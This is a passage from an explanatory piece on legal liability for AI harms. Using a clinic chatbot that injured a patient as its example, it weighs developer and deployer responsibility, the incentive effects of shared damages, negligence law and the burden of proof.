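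### The developer, the deployer or both?

The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it knows the most about how the model was made and can fix a fault once for every deployer. If 1,000 firms each spent $20,000 testing the same model for the same weakness, they would spend $20 million on work the developer might do for $1 million. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

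Supporters of deployer responsibility argue that the developer had no say in the clinic's decision to do without the nurse and could not have priced that risk in advance. If developers paid for every customer's carelessness, they would charge careful clinics more to cover the careless ones, or ban medical uses. A clinic that never had to pay for harm would also have less reason to keep the nurse.

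Making the developer and the deployer each pay a fixed share of damages can weaken their reasons to be careful. Suppose a night nurse would cost a clinic $70,000 a year and prevent $100,000 in expected harm. If the clinic pays 30 per cent of the damages whatever it does, the nurse saves it only $30,000, so it won't hire one. Similarly, if the developer's share is 20 per cent, a check that costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million in harm across its customers saves it only $600,000.

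Negligence law can avoid this by giving each company its own job and judging it on that. If the developer and the firm were both careful, a clinic that doesn't hire the nurse is the only party at fault and pays for the whole injury. Hiring the nurse then saves it $100,000. But the woman receives nothing if everyone was careful, or if she cannot prove who was careless.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* proposes dividing duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These principles can conflict, since the developer has the greatest technical capability but may earn only a few cents from the conversation that injured the woman. Control seems the best starting point, because a company can only be careful about what it can change. Under this principle, the developer would be responsible for weaknesses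 in the original model and for failing to warn about the effects of fine-tuning, the firm for its choice of messages and its tests, and the clinic for letting the tool answer alone.

The woman should not have to work out that division before she can sue, because she has a copy of only one conversation, while the companies have the logs, the contracts and the earlier versions of the model. A court could let her claim from any company whose product or decision contributed to the injury, and require that company to prove what the others did wrong if it wants to recover money from them.
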